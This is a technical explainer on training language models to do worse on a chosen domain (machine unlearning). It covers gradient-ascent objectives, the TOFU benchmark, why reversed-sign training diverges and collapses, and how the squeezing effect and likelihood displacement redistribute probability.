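# Training a model to perform worse on a chosen domain: optimisation dynamics, failure conditions and stability methods

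## What it means to train a model to do worse on one domain

Training a model to do worse on one domain means making its predictions poor on one kind of data, the target domain, while keeping them good on everything else. Developers do this for legal reasons, such as when a person demands that their personal data be deleted, and for safety reasons, such as when a model could help somebody make a weapon. Most research on the subject is called machine unlearning and starts from a language model that has already been trained. The same mathematics applies during a model's initial training and in methods that train one learner against another. In all these cases, higher error on the target domain counts as progress, whereas ordinary training methods assume that error should fall.

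### Loss, gradients and distances between predictions

A language model is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, for which the symbol θ stands collectively. Given some text, the model computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

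If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The loss measures how badly the model predicted. Language models use the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p averaged over the tokens in the data, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is about 0.4 if the model gave it a probability of 0.67, 4.6 if it gave 0.01, and 9.2 if it gave 0.0001. The loss cannot fall below zero, but it has no upper limit.

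Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. The gradient ∇L lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss L would rise if that parameter increased, and each step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the step size. Pretraining runs gradient descent over a huge general corpus, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Gradient ascent changes the minus sign in the update rule to a plus so that the loss rises, which is equivalent to gradient descent on −L.

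The Hessian H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move, also called the curvature. For a small move d, the loss changes by roughly ∇L·d + ½dᵀHd. In *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024) fitted a quadratic of this form to the losses of Phi-1.5, a small language model, during an unlearning run, and the quadratic described most steps well.

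Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly a model spreads probability over all the tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token has the same probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), measures how far predictions q are from predictions p, and is zero only when they agree. The KL divergence of p from a uniform guess over V tokens equals log V minus the entropy of p, so lowering this divergence to push a model towards uniform guessing is the same as raising its entropy. In the three-token example, the entropy is 0.83 and log 3 is 1.10, so the divergence is 0.27.

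### The objective R minus ρF

Anyone who wants a selective failure needs two collections of examples. The forget set represents the target domain, and the model's ordinary loss on it is the forget loss, F. The retain set represents what must survive, and the loss on it is the retain loss, R. Most of the methods in this field start from, or react against, one objective, which is to minimise

R(θ) − ρF(θ)

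The weight ρ sets how strongly training raises the forget loss F. Each step is θ ← θ − η∇R(θ) + ηρ∇F(θ), which descends the loss R on one set of examples and ascends F on the other. Setting ρ to zero gives ordinary training, and removing R gives pure gradient ascent. The combination is usually called gradient difference. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used it with ρ = 1. Bu and colleagues write the same family of objectives as cR − (1−c)F, with c between 0 and 1. Dividing by c gives ρ = (1−c)/c, so c = 0.5 corresponds to ρ = 1 and c = 0.8 to ρ = 0.25.

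Training on all the data lowered the forget loss, and the ascent term is meant to undo this. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the term as an approximate reversal of that part of the original optimisation. The paper also lists common variants. Some methods replace R with the KL divergence between the current and original models' predictions on the retain set, which keeps the model close to its original predictions, whether or not they were correct. Others add an ordinary descent term on a harmless answer to the forget questions, such as "I don't know".

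The terms conflict because the two sets share material. Text about a forbidden subject also contains ordinary grammar, and Bu and colleagues point out that a model may be unable to get worse at the subject without losing some of the grammar. They describe the compromise using Pareto optimality. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model does at least as well on both losses and strictly better on one. This criterion does not determine the value of ρ. They also note that a model that has memorised both sets perfectly, and so has forgotten nothing, is Pareto optimal.

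### Where such objectives arise

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the first motive for unlearning after training to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, whose Article 17 lets individuals demand the erasure of their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take the article to cover trained models as well as stored records, which lawyers still dispute. Retraining without the person's data would satisfy the request but takes too much compute to repeat every time, so researchers look for ways to adjust the existing parameters with less compute. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes how the idea was later extended to capabilities that could help with explosives, biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks.

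Suppression during pretraining applies the same pressure while the model is still learning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models of up to about a billion parameters on educational web text, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field. They first removed the documents that a classifier ranked most medical, up to 20% of the corpus by tokens. They then used the top 5% as the forget set, running one step of gradient ascent on it after every 50 ordinary training steps. Unlike in unlearning, the retain loss is still falling steeply for much of the run, so ordinary learning continually repairs whatever the ascent steps damage.

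In adversarial training the target-domain loss depends on an opponent that adapts. The opponent may be a second network that tries to read some property off the first network's internal representations, while the first network trains to make the property unreadable. If φ stands for the opponent's parameters, the objective becomes

minimise over θ: R(θ) − ρ · min over φ of F(θ, φ)

The inner minimum is the opponent's best result against the current model, and the outer problem is to make even that result poor. The opponent may also be someone who fine-tunes the model after its release, since anyone can train it on the target domain once the developer publishes its parameters. In that case, φ stands for what θ becomes after some number of fine-tuning steps. Glarou and Jaggi train with plain ascent but evaluate the result by its tamper resistance, which is the amount of such fine-tuning needed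 to restore the suppressed performance.

### Two goals under one name

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for two different aims. One is to imitate the retrained model, meaning the model that would result from training from scratch on the retain set alone. The other is to make performance on a whole domain as poor as possible, wherever the model's ability came from. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling the first aim "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for removing an entire concept or behaviour. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) makes a similar distinction but recommends nearly the opposite vocabulary, reserving "machine unlearning" for imitating a retrained model and calling the rest suppression, editing or alignment.

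A model retrained without the forget set may still do fairly well on it. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a model retrained on a dataset of shapes after two circles and a star are removed. The model still classifies the two circles correctly, because plenty of other circles remain, and gets only the star wrong. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) prove in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that if the forget set is a random sample of the training data, the retrained model should be about as accurate on it as on fresh test data.

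Privacy deletion should aim to match a model retrained without the person's records, because her claim concerns the effect those records had on the model. Doing much worse than the retrained model on those records is also a failure. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data, and a loss far above that of comparable unseen text exposes the record much as a suspiciously low loss does.

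Unlearning too aggressively also suppresses answers that the remaining data support. *What Should Remain After Forgetting* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on this damage. Suppose the retrained model would give probability m to some set of answers, and the unlearning method caps that probability at a smaller number α. Then the two models' predictions differ by at least m − α in total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one set of answers. With m = 0.4 and a cap of 0.05, the difference is at least 0.35, however well the rest of the method works.

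For hazardous knowledge, the aim is to remove an ability rather than the influence of particular documents. Deleting documents on toxic molecules achieves little if the textbooks left in the corpus teach the same chemistry, and a perfect imitation of a model retrained without those documents would be just as dangerous as the retrained model. Similarly, Bogen and colleagues note that a model that never saw a copyrighted image of Spiderman may still produce pictures that resemble him, because it generalises from everything else. The forget set is therefore only a sample of the domain, and the loss of ability has to spread to examples outside it. It is hard to stop some of that loss from spreading to harmless knowledge too. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which tests models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, introduced an unlearning method that also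 lowered accuracy in introductory virology and computer security.

Even for hazardous knowledge, "as poor as possible" needs a limit. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) sets the target on WMDP at 25%, the score of random guessing among four options, and on several other benchmarks uses the retrained model's score. A model that scored 0% would be more useful to an attacker than one that scored 25%, because it would have to recognise the right answer to avoid it so reliably, and each reply would rule out one wrong option. Random guessing among four options gives a loss of log 4, about 1.39. The objective R − ρF does not stop the forget loss at that value or at the retrained model's level.

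### The TOFU benchmark

Much of the evidence on unlearning comes from TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for language models. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors from preset attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions, and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. A developer first fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10%).

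Because the authors are fictitious, they do not appear in any model's pretraining data. The retrained model therefore takes little compute to produce, since it is the same base model fine-tuned on only the other authors.

Maini and colleagues score the result on model utility and forget quality. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and general world facts, so one very low score reduces it sharply. Forget quality is based on the truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several false answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true one, with all probabilities adjusted for answer length. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of the model's truth ratios on the forget set with that of the retrained model, and the p-value is the forget quality. A value below 0.05 means the two models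 are distinguishable, while a high value means the model imitates the retrained one well. Yoon and colleagues criticise several later papers for using TOFU's questions without this comparison and simply rewarding a model for not reproducing the answers.

The retrained model's own scores show how misleading that shortcut is. TOFU's version of ROUGE measures how much of the reference answer's wording a reply reproduces in the same order. In *Cascade* (2026), a retrained Llama model with a billion parameters scores 0.40 on the two authors it never saw. Much of that is common phrasing. Maini and colleagues measured 0.36 for the larger Llama-2-7B before it had seen any of the authors, and 0.98 afterwards. A method that drives ROUGE on the forget set to zero therefore overshoots the retrained model by a wide margin.

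Gradient difference overshoots in this way. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU using a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means less of the forgotten material remains. The retrained model scored 0.31 and gradient difference 0.97. On privacy, measured with membership inference attacks, the retrained model scored 1.00 and gradient difference 0.003. This is close to the worst result in the comparison for someone deleting personal data, but someone suppressing a dangerous subject would find the 0.97 encouraging and the privacy score irrelevant.

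The original TOFU experiments had already shown how hard it is to make a model forget chosen data while keeping it usable. None of the four methods Maini and colleagues tried reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the 1% split, even after ten passes over the forget set. On the larger splits, the runs that reached high forget quality produced unusable models, some of which answered in gibberish after two passes. Zhang and colleagues named this rapid loss of general ability catastrophic collapse.

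## Why gradient descent loses its guarantees when its sign is reversed

Ordinary training converges because the cross-entropy loss F cannot fall below zero, which limits how far gradient descent can lower it. Gradient ascent lowers −F, which has no lower bound, so the standard convergence proof fails at the one line that requires one. The rest of the proof still holds, so a run can follow the update rule at every step and still end in catastrophic collapse.

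### The descent lemma

The proof concerns smooth losses. A loss L is smooth with constant M if its gradients at any two points differ by at most M times the distance between the points. For such a loss, one step of gradient descent satisfies

L(θ − η∇L) ≤ L(θ) − η‖∇L‖² + (Mη²/2)‖∇L‖²

where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. The term −η‖∇L‖² is the improvement that the slope predicts, and the last term is the most that curvature can take back. If the learning rate η is at most 1/M, curvature takes back no more than half, which gives the descent lemma:

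L(after the step) ≤ L(before the step) − (η/2)‖∇L‖²

Adding up this inequality over a whole run cancels all the intermediate losses. What remains is

(η/2) Σ‖∇L‖² ≤ L(start) − L(end) ≤ L(start) − inf L

Here inf L, the infimum, is the highest value that L never goes below. Dividing by η/2 gives the usual guarantee:

Σ‖∇L‖² ≤ 2(L(start) − inf L)/η

The right-hand side does not depend on the number of steps. If the loss starts at 3, its floor is 0 and η is 0.1, the squared gradients add up to at most 60, so after 6,000 steps at least one step must have had a squared gradient of 0.01 or less. Training on random batches adds a noise term to the bound, but the standard versions still contain L(start) − inf L.

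Now put −F in place of L. Flipping the sign does not change the size of the curvature, so M is the same and the same learning rates are safe. The lemma becomes

F(after the step) ≥ F(before the step) + (η/2)‖∇F‖²

Every step raises the forget loss F, as intended. But the infimum of −F is minus infinity, so the bound on the summed gradients is infinite and places no limit on them. Reducing the learning rate η does not help, because the bound is infinite for any η. A run with a tenth of the learning rate follows nearly the same path in ten times as many steps.

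Developers often try to stabilise ascent by taking smaller steps. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes gradient ascent on the forget set with a learning rate c times the one used on the retain set, where c is below 1. For small steps, this is the same as minimising R − cF, where R is the retain loss and F is the forget loss. Lowering c weakens the forget term, but the term still has no lower bound, so any stability has to come from the retain loss.

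Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the descent lemma in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* to argue that ordinary descent on a forget set converges without collapse. They assume that the loss is smooth, is never negative, and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, ½‖∇L‖² ≥ μ(L − inf L) for some positive μ. Under this condition, the loss must approach its infimum as the gradient approaches zero. Ascent on the forget loss F is equivalent to descent on −F. Because F has no upper bound, −F has no lower bound, so the right-hand side is infinite everywhere and the condition cannot hold. The theorem covers only descent, so it does not prove that ascent must collapse.

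An experiment on TOFU compared training with R − ρF (ascent on F) and R + ρF (descent on F), changing only the sign, and measured utility on real-world questions and divergence from the original model. At every value of ρ, ascent reduced utility more and took the model further from the original, while descent stayed stable. Reweighting the losses did not remove the difference. However, the comparison favours descent, because the original model had already learned both sets and minimising R + ρF required little further change.

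Their proposed alternative to ascent suggests that the direction of travel matters less than the lack of a stopping point. They first use descent to make the model memorise the forget set even better, then compute

θ(original) + α(θ(original) − θ(memorised))

which is one jump of a chosen length in the opposite direction. The jump points in a similar direction to the change produced by negative preference optimisation, a damped form of ascent. With α = 4, Llama-2-7B reached a forget quality of 0.063 and a utility of 0.650, compared with 0.635 before unlearning. With α = 8, forget quality fell to 0.032, so the length of the jump still needs care, but nothing in the method makes it grow by itself.

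### One example, learned and unlearned

A model with a single parameter shows what the missing floor does to the speed of training. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w is its score for that answer. The loss is then ln(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 2 the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, turns the update rule into an equation for the speed of w:

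dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w) for descent

dw/dt = −1/(1 + e^w) for ascent

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^w and integrating gives exact solutions. The quantity w + e^w starts at 2 + 7.39 = 9.39, then equals 9.39 + t under descent and 9.39 − t under ascent.

| Direction | Score reached | Probability of the correct answer | Time from w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | 4 | 0.98 | 49 |
| Descent | 10 | 0.99995 | 22,027 |
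| Ascent | 0 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Ascent | −10 | 0.00005 | 19.4 |
| Ascent | −100 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 109.4 |

Ascent covers 12 units of score in less than a thousandth of the time that descent takes to cover 8. The speed in both directions is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. Descent slows down because p approaches 1 as the model learns the example, which shrinks the gradient towards zero. Raising the score w from 10 to 11 would take another 37,849 units of time. Ascent speeds up as the model unlearns the example, because p approaches 0 and the speed approaches 1. Each further unit of score then takes about one unit of time, indefinitely.

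Descent doesn't converge to a finite w in this model either, since the loss approaches zero only as w goes to infinity. The lower bound on the loss guarantees that the gradient tends to zero, but not that the parameters converge. Here, w keeps growing, but only logarithmically.

The same calculation shows why ascent is a poor way to rewind training. Starting from w = 10, ascent retraces the path of descent exactly and returns to w = 2, where descent began, after 22,027 units of time. It then continues without slowing and reaches w = −10 after another 19.4 units. With real data, ascent does not even retrace the path, because the original training descended on all the data, whereas unlearning ascends on only the forget set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes ascent as a new trajectory that raises the forget loss without necessarily removing the representations behind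 the forgotten information.

Language models have the same asymmetry. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct token's score is −(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to that token, so its size is close to 1 once the model has forgotten the token. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) identifies this persistent gradient as the reason plain ascent does not converge. It excludes plain ascent from its comparison of 14 unlearning methods and uses it only as an example of a runaway trajectory.

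### How quickly the parameters run away

How fast ascent diverges depends on the shape of the loss and on how the parameters combine. For two-class logistic models, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting model, measured by the change in its scores, grows in proportion to ηt under ascent, where t is the number of steps. The proof assumes that the model has at least as many parameters as there are forget examples, and that the examples' inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. Under the same theorem, growth is logarithmic for negative preference optimisation.

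Gradient ascent on a quadratic loss, F = ½au² with a positive, makes u grow exponentially. The gradient is au, so with step size η, each ascent step multiplies u by 1 + ηa, while each descent step multiplies it by 1 − ηa. Descent shrinks u only when ηa is between 0 and 2, whereas ascent enlarges it for every positive η. With ηa = 0.1, a hundred ascent steps multiply u by about 13,800. With ηa = 0.01, a thousand steps multiply it by about 21,000.

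Exponential and linear growth can both occur in one run. Suppose the forget set contains the same question twice, with opposite answers. The summed loss has a minimum at w = 0, where the model gives each answer a probability of one half. Ascent that starts exactly there stays there because the gradient is zero, but any small displacement grows exponentially, at a rate of about one half per unit of time. Far from zero, the speed levels off at 1 and the growth becomes linear.

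*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) analyses the exponential phase for training that mixes descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set. It treats the dynamics near the original minimum as linear and derives conditions under which the model leaves that minimum, which depend on how noise from random batches accumulates. "Convergence" here means that the model returns to the original minimum and fails to unlearn, so forgetting requires some local divergence. The local analysis does not determine how far the model goes after leaving.

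Depth makes the growth faster still. Consider a chain of k layers, each a single number u, so that the wrong answer's lead over the correct one is u^k. Once this lead is large, the forget loss is roughly equal to it. The derivative with respect to any one layer is the product of the others, so under ascent

du/dt ≈ u^(k−1)

With one layer, u grows linearly, and with two it grows exponentially. With three, u = u₀/(1 − u₀t), where u₀ is the starting value, so u becomes infinite at t = 1/u₀. In the exact solution starting from u₀ = 1, by t = 1 u reaches 2 with one layer and about 2.72 with two, and becomes infinite with three. A computer takes finite steps, so it never produces a true infinity this way, but the numbers soon become too large to be useful. The smoothness constant M also grows with the weights, so a learning rate that was safe at the start may later be too large for even the single-step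 guarantee to hold.

In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, normalisation layers rescale the internal activations, which weakens the compounding seen in a chain of multiplied numbers. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument for multilayer perceptrons, the feedforward networks that also form part of every transformer layer. It defines the margin as the highest score of any wrong token minus the score of the correct one. When the margin is positive, the loss lies between the margin and the margin plus ln V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 32,000, ln V is 10.4, so a loss of 100 requires a margin of at least 89.6. The scores must therefore go to infinity if the loss does.

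The scores are the final layer's weights multiplied by the activations entering that layer. If the activations stay within limits, the weights must grow without limit. If the activations grow without limit, the final layer's gradient becomes arbitrarily large at some steps, because it equals those activations times the error in the scores, which does not fade. Garg's group also shows that the gradients of earlier layers grow with the final layer's weights, because they pass back through those weights. This last result needs assumptions that stop the growing part of the signal from cancelling out on the way back.

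The proofs cover pure ascent, but Garg and colleagues measured similar growth under gradient difference. They trained Phi-1.5 on TOFU's 10% split using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The gradient norm in the feedforward layers reached 10⁵ within 1,000 iterations. When they passed the added matrices through a sine function, which bounds every entry, the norm stayed between 10 and 100. Weights and gradients grew far more in the feedforward layers than in the attention layers.

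### What clipping, AdamW and weight decay change

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit c, so one step can move the parameters by at most ηc, and T steps by at most ηcT. Weights that would otherwise grow exponentially or faster then grow at most linearly. Clipping has little effect on the one-example model, where the gradient never exceeds 1. In the chain of layers, it limits the weights more than the loss, because if each of three layers grows in proportion to time, their product still grows with the cube of time.

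AdamW, the optimiser in most of these experiments, controls the step size more tightly. It keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square, and updates

θ ← θ − η·m/√v − ηλθ

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. When a parameter's gradient is steady, m/√v has a size of about 1, so the parameter moves by about η per step whether its gradient is 0.001 or 1,000. An exploding gradient no longer produces exploding steps. But the parameter also keeps moving at the same speed in the same direction, and −F is as bottomless as before.

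Under AdamW, multiplying the forget loss by 0.1 leaves pure ascent almost unchanged, because it shrinks m and √v equally and the update divides m by √v. Only a lower learning rate slows the ascent. If the objective also contains a retain loss, the weight on the forget loss still matters because it changes the direction of the combined gradient.

The last term, −ηλθ, is weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero and can in principle keep ascent from continuing without limit. In the one-example model, adding a decay term −λw stops ascent near w = −1/λ, where the decay balances the gradient. With the common setting λ = 0.01, this is w = −100, where the loss is 100 and the correct answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Under AdamW, a steady gradient of either sign similarly moves a parameter towards a magnitude of 1/λ, or 100, whereas weights in a language model are typically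 around 0.01. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, approaching that magnitude would take around ten million steps.

Stronger decay would bring the balance point closer, but it would also shrink weights that the model needs for everything else. In deep models it may not produce a stable balance. For the chain of three layers, the equation becomes du/dt ≈ u² − λu, and any u above λ still grows without bound. Garg and colleagues leave open whether an explicit weight penalty in the loss could stabilise gradient difference.

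### The collapse measured on TOFU

Zhang's group published detailed curves of plain gradient ascent in 2024. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all of TOFU for five epochs, then ran ten epochs of ascent on the forget set. They used AdamW with weight decay of 0.01, batches of 32 and a learning rate that rose to 10⁻⁵ during the first epoch and fell steadily afterwards. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

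When forgetting 1% of the data, the model was evaluated after every gradient step. Training took about a dozen steps, with ten passes over 40 question-answer pairs in batches of 32. Forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then dropped sharply, and adding a retain loss did not move the peak. On the 5% and 10% splits, forget quality peaked below the 0.05 threshold and then fell to nearly zero. Utility quickly dropped to zero, while predictions moved far from the original model's and the answers became gibberish.

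Forget quality falls after the peak because ascent first moves the model towards the retrained model's fluent but wrong answers, then past them.

Stopping at the peak would avoid the worst damage, but Zhang and colleagues found that its timing varied widely between tasks with no discernible pattern. One possible reason can be seen in the one-example model, where ascent under gradient flow takes 22,035 units of time to bring the score down to 0 from 10, 2,988 from 8, and 8.4 from 2. The time depends exponentially on how well the model had learned the example, and a forget set contains examples learned to different degrees. AdamW's normalisation shortens the time for well-learned examples, so the effect should be weaker in practice. Computing forget quality also requires the retrained model, and a developer who already had that model would not need to unlearn. Outside a benchmark, the developer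 has to stop on an indirect signal, such as a rise in the retain loss.

Later experiments mostly reproduced the collapse. Huang and colleagues reran the TOFU trajectories with Llama-2-7B on the 5% split. Under plain ascent, forget quality rose at first, then utility dropped suddenly, and then forget quality collapsed. In a comparison by Garg and colleagues on the 10% split, Phi-1.5's utility fell from 0.52 before ascent to 0.00 afterwards. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* also reports a utility of 0.000, with the retain loss exploding within tens of steps. On MUSE, a benchmark that uses BBC news articles, plain ascent reduced Llama-2-7B's score from 55.2 to 0 on the knowledge it should have kept.

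Gradient difference can do comparable damage. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned hazardous biology with this method. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 58.5 to 42.6, and its instruction-following rate fell from 99% to 0%. On Llama-3-8B, the same method lowered MMLU from 63.8 to 46.2 but left instruction-following at 89.8%.

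Some runs of plain ascent damage the model much less. The main results table in Huang's paper gives Llama-2-7B a utility of 0.633 after the last epoch of ascent on TOFU, almost the same as the original 0.635, which is hard to reconcile with the trajectories in the same paper. In another comparison in *Stable Forgetting*, plain ascent made GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small language model, forget memorised passages, and a measure of how easily they could be extracted fell from 67.6 to 1.9. Reasoning accuracy barely changed, from 49.8 to 49.7, although perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on general text, rose from 11.5 to 15.8. Ascent can evidently produce a usable model if the run ends early enough. A larger forget set means more steps per epoch, so ten epochs on TOFU's 10% split take about 125 steps instead of a dozen.

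The model collapses while every parameter is still close to its starting value. With AdamW and a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵, six steps can change each parameter by no more than about 0.00006, less than a hundredth of a typical weight. The reversed loss has no lower bound, which explains why nothing halts the run, but not why such small changes, made to suppress answers about two fictitious authors, damage the model's answers to everything else.

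## How pushing down one answer changes all the others

A model's probabilities for the next token add up to one, so the probability that an ascent step takes from one token must go to others. Most of it goes to the token that was already most likely, and the remaining tokens often lose probability too. The model uses the same parameters for every input, so part of the change also affects its predictions on inputs unrelated to the forget set.

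### One ascent step on the scores

Suppose the forget set contains a single context and a single target token. The derivative of the loss with respect to the target's score is again −(1 − p(target)), and with respect to any other token's score zₖ it is pₖ. One ascent step of size η therefore changes the scores as follows:

z(target) ← z(target) − η(1 − p(target))

zₖ ← zₖ + ηpₖ for every other token k

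Every other score rises in proportion to the probability its token already had. The table applies the rule to four possible answers, with D as the target and η = 1. Real steps are much smaller, but they add up in the same way.

| Answer | Before | After one step | After five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.708 | 0.980 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.016 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.072 | 0.004 |
| D (target) | 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.00001 |

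In the first step, A's probability rises by 0.108, but D's falls by less than 0.04. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, even though their scores rose by 0.25 and 0.10, because A's score rose by 0.60 and softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

For small steps, the log-probability of a non-target answer k changes by

η(pₖ − c), where c = Σp² − p(target)

and the sum runs over all the answers. An answer gains only if its probability is above c. Here c is 0.435 − 0.05 = 0.385, so only A qualifies. If the target were A instead, c would be 0.435 − 0.60, which is negative, and every alternative would gain. One step would then take A from 0.60 to 0.454 and raise B, C and D to 0.362, 0.125 and 0.059.

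An unlearning run usually starts in that harmless situation, because the model has memorised the answers it is meant to forget. As ascent on A continues, the first two steps raise the probabilities of B, C and D, but from the third step on, B rises while C and D fall. By then A's probability is down to 0.27, and c has risen above zero. The push on the other scores, ηpₖ, does not weaken as the target's probability falls, so ascent on a token the model has already forgotten mainly makes the leading alternative more dominant.

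### The squeezing effect in trained models

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. For a softmax classifier with fixed input features, they proved that an ascent step always lowers the target's probability and raises that of the likeliest alternative. Both results follow from the score rule, because the step lowers only the target's score and raises the likeliest alternative's score the most. If the distribution is uniform, all the alternatives gain probability equally. The more peaked the distribution is, and the less likely the target was before the step, the more of the other answers lose probability.

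Their experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The DPO loss is

−log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), β is a constant, and r⁺ and r⁻ are the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, each measured relative to the starting model. Its gradient combines descent on the preferred answer's loss with ascent on the rejected one's. If somebody else wrote the rejected answers, the model often finds them unlikely from the start, which is where squeezing should be worst.

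Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They tracked the probabilities of many other responses, including paraphrases, answers to different questions and random strings of words. During DPO nearly all of these probabilities fell, and often the preferred answer's did too. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely next token at each position of the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answer more slowly, from −130 to −90.

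The most likely tokens at successive positions need not form a sensible answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that models trained this way tend to repeat phrases because probability increasingly concentrates on those tokens. This is plausible, but the probability curves do not test it directly.

One experiment tested whether an unlikely target makes squeezing worse. Before DPO, a model was fine-tuned on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so the rejected answers were no longer unlikely. Other responses then lost probability more slowly during DPO. After four epochs of DPO, this model's replies beat those of the ordinary pipeline 69% of the time with ChatGPT as the judge, and 60% with Claude.

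Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, reproduced the effect in a minimal softmax classifier with 50 classes. They compared an ordinary descent step with ascent on a flat distribution, on a likely class and on a very unlikely one, then repeated the test with 1,000 classes. They report extreme squeezing for the very unlikely class and an update that "effectively freezes", with a largest change of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The formula above explains the freezing, because once one class has nearly all the probability, almost none is left to move. The scores still move apart by about 2η at every step, so the parameters keep changing while the predictions barely do. Multiplying the update by a factor that shrinks for unlikely targets, about 0.38 in this case, left the distribution less concentrated.

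They also measured DPO on Pythia-410M. The preferred answer's log-probability fell by 11.90, which divides its probability by about 150,000. The rejected answer fell by 26.35 and the remaining responses by 24.76, while the top choice rose by 5.85. The effect varies greatly, even between models of similar size. On the same data, the preferred answer fell by 6.24 on Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 on LLaMA-7B.

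Several later papers trace the problem to unrestrained gradient ascent. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, attributes it to "improperly applied gradient ascent". *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the problem in vision-language models when the model already assigns a low probability to the rejected answer.

In reinforcement learning, squeezing can also become hard to reverse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, point out that a model trained on its own attempts stops producing answers whose probability has vanished, so it never learns that they were right. They fed correct solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems into Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that its top choice matched the next token 83.84% of the time, while its top eight choices included it 97.47% of the time. They conclude that collapsing onto the top choice must eliminate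 about 16% of valid reasoning paths, but this overstates the loss, because a model that departs from the written solution at one token may still solve the problem another way.

### Why the preferred answer falls

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall of the preferred answer likelihood displacement, and they dispute that squeezing causes it. Their counterargument starts from the same score rule. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers are single tokens following the same prompt, and the prompt's internal representation is fixed. Descent on the preferred answer changes the scores by +η(1 − p⁺) for that answer and −ηpₖ for every other. Ascent on the rejected answer adds −η(1 − p⁻) for that answer and +ηpₖ for every other. The total is

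+η for the preferred answer, −η for the rejected answer, and 0 for everything else

The squeezing terms cancel exactly, so the preferred answer's probability can only rise. If C were the preferred answer in the table, one step would raise its probability from 0.10 to 0.24, whereas ascent on D alone lowers it to 0.072. Razin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for continuous training.

Ren and Sutherland accept that the terms cancel when the contexts are identical, but argue that squeezing dominates when they differ. The contexts differ in answers of more than one token, because after the first token where the two answers diverge, each push acts on a context that doesn't occur in the other answer.

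Displacement also occurs where that defence is unavailable. Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, with most of the lost probability going to variants such as "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and sharply raised that of "Yes".

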